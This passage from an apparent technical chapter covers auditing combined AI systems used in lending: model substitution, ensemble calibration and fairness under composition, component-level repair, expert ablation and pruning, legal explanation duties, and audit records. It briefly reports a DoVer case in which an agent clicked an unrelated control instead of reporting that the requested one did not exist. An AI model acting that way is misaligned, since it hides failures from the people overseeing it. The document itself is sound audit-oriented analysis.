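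A signature proves only who made the statement, so a developer could still sign "Fable 5" after quietly weakening Fable. Secure hardware could address this by computing a code from the weights it has loaded and signing that code itself, but customers would then have to trust the hardware's maker.

The statement would also have to define what counts as the same model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats a fine-tuned variant of the advertised model as a substitute. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) also counts hidden additions to the prompt and compressed weights, if they change the output. Under these definitions, all the methods Anthropic listed for weakening Fable could count as substitution, except perhaps steering vectors, which neither paper mentions. A code computed only from the main weights would reveal none of these methods, so the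 statement would need to cover added instructions, extra weights and any changes to the model's internal activity.

### Answers with more than one author

Some answers come from more than one model. If a classifier stops Claude partway through an answer that is already appearing on screen, a fallback model can continue from the partial text. Anthropic marks the boundary, so each sentence can still be traced to one model. But the response names the requested model at the start, and a program that records only that name will attribute the whole answer to that model. The second model's text also depends on the first's, and Tian's results suggest that it may imitate the first model's style.

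Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist whom Goldman interviewed, suspected but could not confirm that GPT-5 sometimes sent parts of one question to different models and combined their answers, which could explain contradictions. OpenAI's system card describes only a choice between models.

A service could also collect complete answers from several models and have another model rewrite them as one text. This works like a stack whose second-level model outputs sentences instead of a score. Suppose two drafts give a missed payment as the reason for refusing a loan, the third gives high debt, and the final letter includes both reasons. The mention of debt probably came from the third draft, but the rewriting model could have added it from the application. If the service saved the drafts, an auditor could remove the third one, run the rewriting model again several times, and see how often the letter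 no longer mentions debt. Computing Shapley values for three drafts would require testing all eight combinations of them and choosing a way to score each letter. Agreement between two drafts is also weak evidence for a reason, because language models often share errors.

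## Auditing a combined system part by part

An auditor may know which models produced an output but have test results only for each model separately. For example, a vendor may supply results for its credit score, and a bank may have tested each member of an ensemble before combining them. Whether these results hold for the combined system depends on the property tested and on how the models' outputs are combined.

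### Which findings carry over

The table covers four properties a bank might check in each of its loan models. A calibrated model's probabilities match the outcomes, so 70 per cent of the applicants it scores at 0.7 repay.

| Property of every model | Average of the models | Majority vote | Router picks one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output stays within set limits | holds | holds | holds |
| Output never falls as income rises | holds | holds for yes/no votes, can fail with three or more options | can fail |
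| Output is calibrated | fails unless the models always agree | can fail | can fail |
| Model approves equal shares of two groups | can fail | can fail | can fail |

A stack guarantees none of the four, because its second-level model can have negative weights. For instance, with weights of 2 and −1, scores of 0.9 and 0.1 give a combined score of 1.7.

The first row is easy to prove. If every model's score lies between 0.1 and 0.9, so does any average whose weights are positive and add up to 1. A vote returns a label that some member gave, and a router returns one model's output unchanged. Averaging can still break a rule that allows only certain values. For example, if every model offers a loan of either 5,000 or 10,000, the average may be 7,500.

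As explained earlier, averaging preserves the second property. In a yes/no vote, a higher income can turn a model's no into a yes but not the reverse, so the number of yes votes can't fall. With three options, the property can fail because the largest group of votes can split. Suppose three of seven models vote to refuse an applicant and four vote for a small loan, so the applicant gets the small loan. After the applicant gets a pay rise, two of those four models vote for a large loan instead. The three refusals are now the largest group, so the applicant is refused.

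A router can break this property even with two options, as in the earlier example of a pay rise, and the effect can reach well beyond the router's cut-off. With income in thousands, suppose the router sends incomes below 40 to model 1 and all others to model 2:

$$f_1 = 0.40 + 0.010\cdot\text{income}, \qquad f_2 = 0.20 + 0.012\cdot\text{income}$$

Each model's score rises with income, but the system's score drops from 0.80 to 0.68 at 40,000 and does not return to 0.80 until 50,000. If the bank lends at 0.75, it approves incomes from 35,000 to just under 40,000, refuses those from 40,000 to about 45,800, and approves those above that. To rule this out, an auditor has to check that model 2 scores applicants at the income cut-off at least as high as model 1 does, whatever their other features. This requires running both models on the same applicants, which the system never does in normal use.

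Shifting gradually from one model to the other does not solve the problem. Suppose one model gives everyone a score of 0.8 and the other gives everyone 0.6. If the weight shifts from the first to the second as income rises, the combined score falls from 0.8 to 0.6, even though neither model uses income.

### Calibrated models with an uncalibrated average

Suppose that half of all applicants have a good income and, independently, half have a good credit history. Of those with both, 90 per cent repay. Of those with only one, 50 per cent repay, and of those with neither, 10 per cent. A model that uses only income is calibrated if it predicts a 0.7 probability of repayment for applicants with a good income and 0.3 for the rest. A model that uses only credit history is calibrated if it does the same for good and bad histories. The average of the two predictions is too low for applicants with both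 advantages (0.7, when 90 per cent repay) and too high for applicants with neither (0.3, when 10 per cent repay), because each model uses only half the evidence and averaging does not add the two halves together.

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, state the general result: any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated. For two models, this takes only a few lines to prove. Let $Y$ be 1 if an applicant repays and 0 otherwise, let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the two scores, and let $q = wp_1 + (1-w)p_2$ be their average, with $w$ between 0 and 1. For any calibrated score $p$, the averages over all applicants satisfy $E[Yp] = E[p^2]$. Since both models are calibrated,

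$$E[Yq] = w\,E[p_1^2] + (1-w)\,E[p_2^2] = E[q^2] + w(1-w)\,E[(p_1-p_2)^2]$$

If $q$ were also calibrated, the last term would be zero, which happens only if the two models always give the same score. Ranjan and Gneiting recommend recalibrating the average with a fitted curve. In the example, the curve would turn 0.7 into 0.9 and 0.3 into 0.1.

The share of an ensemble's members that vote to approve a loan is not a reliable estimate of the probability that the applicant will repay it. If every member gives an applicant a calibrated 0.6 probability of repaying and votes yes above 0.5, the vote is unanimous, but 40 per cent of such applicants default.

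With a router, the result depends on which applicants the auditor used to test each model. A model that gives every applicant a 0.6 probability of repaying is calibrated if 60 per cent of all applicants repay. If the router sends it only self-employed applicants, of whom 40 per cent repay, its scores are too high. The routed system is calibrated if each model is calibrated on the applicants the router sends to it, so a vendor's test on the general population is not enough.

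Poor calibration can also have causes unrelated to combining models. Pratama and Tseng's credit stack missed its own calibration target, but its training gave extra weight to defaults, which distorts probabilities by itself.

### Equal approval rates that do not combine

Suppose a bank lends only if two models both approve, and each model approves half of group A and half of group B. With four applicants in each group, the approvals might be as follows.

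| | Model 1 approves | Model 2 approves | Both approve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | applicants 1 and 2 | applicants 1 and 2 | 50 per cent |
| Group B | applicants 1 and 2 | applicants 3 and 4 | none |

If one approval were enough, the bank would lend to 50 per cent of group A and 100 per cent of group B. The same two models can therefore disadvantage either group, depending on the combining rule. Separate reports on each model would show 50 per cent approval for both groups under either rule. To find the problem, an auditor needs both models' outputs for each applicant.

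Averaging scores before applying a cut-off has the same effect. If approval means a score of 0.9 and refusal means 0.1, everyone in group B averages 0.5, so a cut-off of 0.6 refuses the whole group and a cut-off of 0.4 approves it. If three models each approve half of a group, a majority vote can approve anywhere from 25 to 75 per cent of it.

For routing, suppose model 1 approves 80 per cent of each group and model 2 approves 40 per cent. If the router sends 90 per cent of group A but 10 per cent of group B to model 1, and its choice within each group is unrelated to who would be approved, the system approves 76 per cent of group A and 44 per cent of group B.

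Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, study such problems in general. They mainly use individual fairness, which requires that people who are similar for the purpose of a task have similar chances:

$$|p_u - p_v| \le D(u,v)$$

Dwork and Ilvento prove that a set of classifiers can each satisfy a fairness condition while their combination violates it. The condition is $|p_u - p_v| \le D(u,v)$, where $p_u$ and $p_v$ are two people's chances of approval and $D(u,v)$ measures how much they differ in ways that matter for the task. Suppose two applicants have chances of 0.2 and 0.1 at each of two lenders, and $D$ is 0.1. If the lenders decide independently, the applicants' chances of getting at least one loan are 0.36 and 0.19, a gap of 0.17, which exceeds $D$. With chances of 0.6 and 0.5 at each lender, the gap would shrink to 0.09. Dwork and Ilvento show that this kind of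 combination satisfies the condition when everyone's chances at each lender are at least one half.

Group averages can also raise a misleading alarm. In one of their examples, everyone in group B has a 0.75 chance of acceptance, while half of group A has a chance of 1 and half has 0.5, so both groups average 0.75. If people can apply twice and need only one acceptance, the rates become 0.9375 for B and 0.875 for A. The groups' rates are no longer equal, even though the gap in chances between any two people has shrunk or stayed the same. If applicants needed both acceptances, B would have the lower rate, at 0.5625 compared with 0.625 for A.

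Their analysis of advertising resembles the problem with routing. Suppose an employer bids half the time to show a job advertisement to each of two equally qualified people. A seller of household goods, who always outbids the employer, bids for the first person 80 per cent of the time and the second 20 per cent. The first person then sees the job advertisement 10 per cent of the time and the second 40 per cent, although the employer treated them alike. An employer who notices that too few women see the advertisement might bid more for women in general. That could equalise the totals for men and women but still fail to reach new mothers, for whom the seller bids most. The employer may not be allowed to record who is a parent.

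As a remedy, Dwork and Ilvento also suggest choosing the task by lottery, with the same odds for everyone, and then running that task's fair classifier. A lottery between the two loan models would likewise approve 60 per cent of both groups. A lottery can even make a fair system from unfair parts. If one model approves 60 per cent of A and 40 per cent of B, and the other does the reverse, an even lottery approves half of each group. Pass or fail results for the individual models are therefore not proof of whether the whole system is fair. However, a lottery ignores whatever made one model more suitable for a particular applicant.

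### Repairing one component at a time

When a combined system makes a mistake, an engineer wants to know which component to fix. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016) studied this problem in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, using a system that captions photographs. A visual detector lists words for what is in the image. A language model without access to the image turns the words into 500 possible captions, and a reranker picks the one that fits the image best.

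Researchers paid people online to correct the output of one component in an image-captioning system, then put the correction back into the system and ran the remaining components again. The workers could add or remove words in the detector's list, delete senseless or ungrammatical captions, or choose the best of the reranker's top ten captions. Other workers then rated the final captions for 1,000 images.

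| Component repaired | Satisfactory captions (per cent) |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8 |
| Visual detector | 68.0 |
| Language model | 59.3 |
| Reranker | 73.6 |
| All three | 86.9 |

The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most. The reranker came out ahead partly because it runs last, so no later component can undo its repaired choice. Repairing it could not help with the 19.2 per cent of images for which most workers found no good caption in the top ten. The gains from separate repairs total 27.5 percentage points and the gain from joint repair is 29.1, so the effects were roughly additive on average.

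They did not always add up for individual images. In one case, the detector wrongly listed "computer" for a picture of a teddy bear wearing glasses. After workers corrected the list, the language model gave a low probability to a bear in glasses and produced a worse caption, about a person. Correcting the detector's words for activities lowered the overall share of satisfactory captions from 57.8 to 57.1 per cent. Improving one component can thus make the system worse, because the next component can't use the improved output.

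Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, found a similar problem in a customer-service agent made of four language-model calls. The first rewrites the customer's request, the second plans, the third selects a software tool and the fourth writes the reply. To find which step was to blame, they replaced one step's output with a stronger model's and reran the later steps. Another model scored how badly the agent failed. Replacing the tool selection reduced the failure score most, by 1.02, compared with 0.36 for the rewritten request.

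They then tried to repair each step by adding five corrected examples to its instructions. The table gives the change in the failure score, so negative numbers are improvements.

| Model running the agent | Examples added to tool selection | Examples added to request rewriting |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | +0.24 | −0.19 |
| Qwen3-32B | +0.68 | −0.66 |
| Llama 4 Scout | −0.01 | −0.40 |

This repair worked worst on the step that had received the most blame. The difference between the two columns was statistically significant for the first two models, but the improvement from repairing the rewriting step was not significant by itself. Yoon and Kim suggest that later steps adapt to the usual errors of earlier ones, so correcting those errors disrupts them. A simpler possibility is that the five examples led the agent to select worse tools. Directly supplying the correct tool selection lowered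 GPT-4o-mini's failure score by 2.01, so better selections helped. The diagnosis correctly identified where a perfect output would help most, but it did not predict the effect of an imperfect repair.

A failure may also have no single component to blame. *DoVer* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 29 failures of a team of language-model agents. Earlier researchers had labelled one step in each failure as faulty, but *DoVer* considered 14 of those labels uncertain. In one failure, the coordinating agent told another to click a control that did not exist, and the second agent clicked an unrelated one instead of reporting the problem. The paper proposes editing a suspected step and running the system again from there. This turned 18 to 28 per cent of failed attempts into successes on two sets of tasks, and several edits could each fix the same failure.

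Blame can also depend on a convention. The rules in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) assign the failure to a fact-checking agent if it misses a fact that an earlier agent invented. An auditor with a different purpose might reasonably blame the earlier agent, whose error started the problem.

Another test is to leave a component out. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) compared versions of an agent on questions that require several facts. The agent scored 0.233 with tool use alone and 0.177 with every available component. It ran on a small model with 8 billion parameters, so larger models may work better with the extra components.

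### What removing an expert can show

Researchers use a similar test on mixture-of-experts networks, removing an expert and measuring how the output changes. They can set the expert's contribution to zero and leave the others as they are, which tests what that contribution did. Or they can block the expert so that the router selects the next-best one, which tests whether the other experts can make up for its absence, so an expert that matters in the first test may not matter in the second.

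If experts can substitute for one another, a small change after removing one of them is hard to interpret. Suppose a model can recognise a missed payment as long as it has either of two experts. Removing either one alone changes nothing, so testing them separately suggests that both are irrelevant, even though removing both would destroy the ability.

Engmann, Adriano and Giese (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, measured this redundancy. They removed the most heavily weighted of the eight selected experts, by setting them to zero, in one layer of OLMoE at a time. In the early and middle layers they tested, removing seven of the eight lowered the model's probability for the correct next token by less than 8 per cent, as a geometric average. In the last layer, removing two lowered it by 14 per cent and removing seven by 35 per cent. These are averages over encyclopaedia text, so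 some tokens may have depended heavily on one expert even in the early layers.

They also tested whether routing statistics show which experts matter. In each test, they used 200 tokens and removed the selected expert that ranked highest on a statistic, such as how often the router uses it, and then the one that ranked lowest. None of the four statistics reliably predicted which removal would do more harm, at any of five layers in three models. The expert's routing weight on the token being processed did predict it, but only in OLMoE's last layer. Tests of this size could have missed weak effects. Still, an auditor should not assume that the expert used most often in a routing log was the most important one.

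Removing some experts has specific effects. In Ternovtsii and Bilak's small model with one-neuron experts, removing one expert cut the probability of "brain" after "The patient was diagnosed with a serious" from 15.6 to 3.9 per cent. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) looked for experts that might hold a particular fact, using questions that a model answers correctly in some languages and wrongly in others. Removing those experts prevented correct answers much more often than removing random ones, though far from always. By contrast, *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) removed one expert linked to a concept, such as religion or clock times, and found that this did not reliably cause more loss than removing a similar expert not linked to the concept. For clock times, the model's probability started at 99.98 per cent, so it had little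 room to fall.

If removing an expert clearly changes an output, and removing a comparable expert changes it less, this supports the claim that the first expert mattered for that output, though it may do other things too. Lasy and colleagues found that a typical expert handles several unrelated topics, so removing one to suppress a topic may also harm performance on others that nobody tested.

### Why pruned models still work

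Engineers prune experts (remove them permanently) to save memory, because all the experts have to be in memory even if the router selects only a few per token. Removing half the experts in one 122-billion-parameter model would cut its memory use from about 240 to 125 gigabytes.

Several 2026 studies report that models tolerate a good deal of pruning. *Towards Robust Calibration Dataset for Domain-General Mixture of Experts Pruning* (2026) reports that OpenAI's gpt-oss models kept their original performance with about half of their experts removed, and did best with about a quarter removed. Zhou and colleagues pruned neurons inside the experts of six models. The models kept 90 to 98 per cent of their performance with 75 per cent of the neurons left, and 44 to 88 per cent with half left.

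Successful pruning does not show that the removed experts did nothing. Engmann and colleagues argue that pruning can succeed because most choices of what to remove in the early layers are nearly harmless, not because the engineers identified useless experts. The losses also depend on which experts are removed together. *Higher-order pruning of experts in mixture-of-experts language models* (Tseng, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) estimates the damage to a token's processing from the square of the total contribution removed. If two experts each contribute 3 units to the same token, the estimate is 9 for removing either one but 36 for removing both. If they contribute to different tokens, the two estimates add up to 18.

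Choosing experts based on these joint effects helped most when pruning was heavy. With half the experts removed, the method won every test on long coding tasks against an otherwise similar one that scores each expert separately, by up to 6.1 percentage points. Across all pruning levels, however, it ranked first of five methods in only 39 per cent of comparisons, so scoring experts separately is often good enough for compression.

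Pruning is less suitable for an audit. Engineers choose which experts to remove by running the model on sample text, often computer code or mathematics, and then measure average scores on standard tests. An expert that matters only for a rare kind of loan application could disappear without affecting those averages. Researchers have also found that some safety behaviour depends on only a few experts. A pruned model therefore needs its own tests, especially if the engineers also adjust the remaining experts, because earlier findings about those experts may no longer apply. *Reconstruction-Optimized Expert Pruning for Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (Markovic-Voronov, Prastakos and colleagues, 2026), for example, adjusts them to make each layer's output resemble the original.

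### Legal duties: the decision or the components

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles a refused applicant to the specific principal reasons for the refusal. A lender cannot just state that the applicant failed to reach the required score. Nor can it just describe how an ensemble works, because the reasons must explain the decision. Under the official commentary, however, if an application goes through automated scoring and then a human assessment, the reasons must come from the stage that the applicant failed. A bank that requires approval from two models in turn could follow the same logic, but this would not work if the bank averaged the models' outputs, because there would be no single stage that the applicant failed.

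European data protection law also concentrates on the result for the individual. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which the EU's Court of Justice decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth 10 euros a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Explaining how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula or a description of every step would not. For a routed system, such an explanation has to take the router into account, because a higher income can send an applicant to a different expert that gives a lower score. A company that claims the information is a trade secret must give it to the court or data protection authority, which weighs the two sides' interests.

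A component's output can also count as a decision itself. In its *SCHUFA* judgment of December 2023, the same Court held that producing a credit score is an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. So when one company's score feeds into another's model, as in the chain Chen and colleagues simulated, the company that supplies the score may have duties of its own.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act entitles people to an explanation from the organisation that used a high-risk AI system to make a significant decision about them. The explanation must cover the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Again, it does not have to account for each member or expert. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness count as high-risk, but systems for detecting financial fraud do not. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the starting date, but in November 2025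 the European Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, so the date for lenders depends on the amended timetable.

US guidance on model risk is the main example of rules about components. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued the best-known version in 2011, and regulators have since revised their approach. Under the 2011 guidance, banks should validate each model's design, data and results, including models they buy from vendors. They should also consider the aggregate risk, because models may depend on one another or share data and assumptions. Separate validation reports would not cover this aggregate risk. The guidance also would not entitle a refused applicant to an explanation, since its purpose is to protect banks from their own models' errors.

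### Records an auditor needs

For every kind of system, the records have to be linked by applicant, because auditors can't tell from each model's summary statistics whether two models approve the same people. The table lists what else to save.

| System | Save with each decision | Keep for later tests |
|---|---|---|
| Average or boosted sum | each member's score, the weights, any conversion to a probability, and the cut-off | the data used to fill in unknown features |
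| Vote | each member's vote and the score behind it, and the number of votes required | the members' cut-offs and the rule for ties |
| Stack | each member's score and the second-level model's output | the out-of-fold predictions used for training, and reference cases common to all models |
| Mixture-of-experts network | the exact text, and the selected experts and their weights for each token and layer | the model's weights and the same version of the serving software |
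| Model router | the model requested, the model that answered, and the reason for the choice | the router's version, and access to the models it did not choose |
| Several models working in sequence | each step's input, output and acting model, in order | the ability to edit one step and run the rest again |
| Merged or pruned model | the version that made the decision | the original models, the method used, and tests of the final model |

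The entry for models working in sequence follows the trace format in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*. Each trace also numbers the steps, which matters when the same model acts more than once.

The log for a mixture-of-experts network is large but manageable. If each selection takes four bytes, two for the expert's number and two for its weight, the 400,000 selections for the 500-token application described earlier take 1.6 megabytes, and those for a million such applications take 1.6 terabytes. The experts' outputs would take thousands of times as much space, so it is more practical to save only the selections and recompute the outputs for the few applications that someone examines.

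Most of the other records are small, but getting access to the models can be difficult. A bank can save five member scores with every decision at almost no cost. But to check whether an applicant would have got the loan from the other model, the auditor must run a model that never processed the application, and a vendor may have already withdrawn it. A contract for an outside model should therefore specify how long the vendor will keep each version available for testing.
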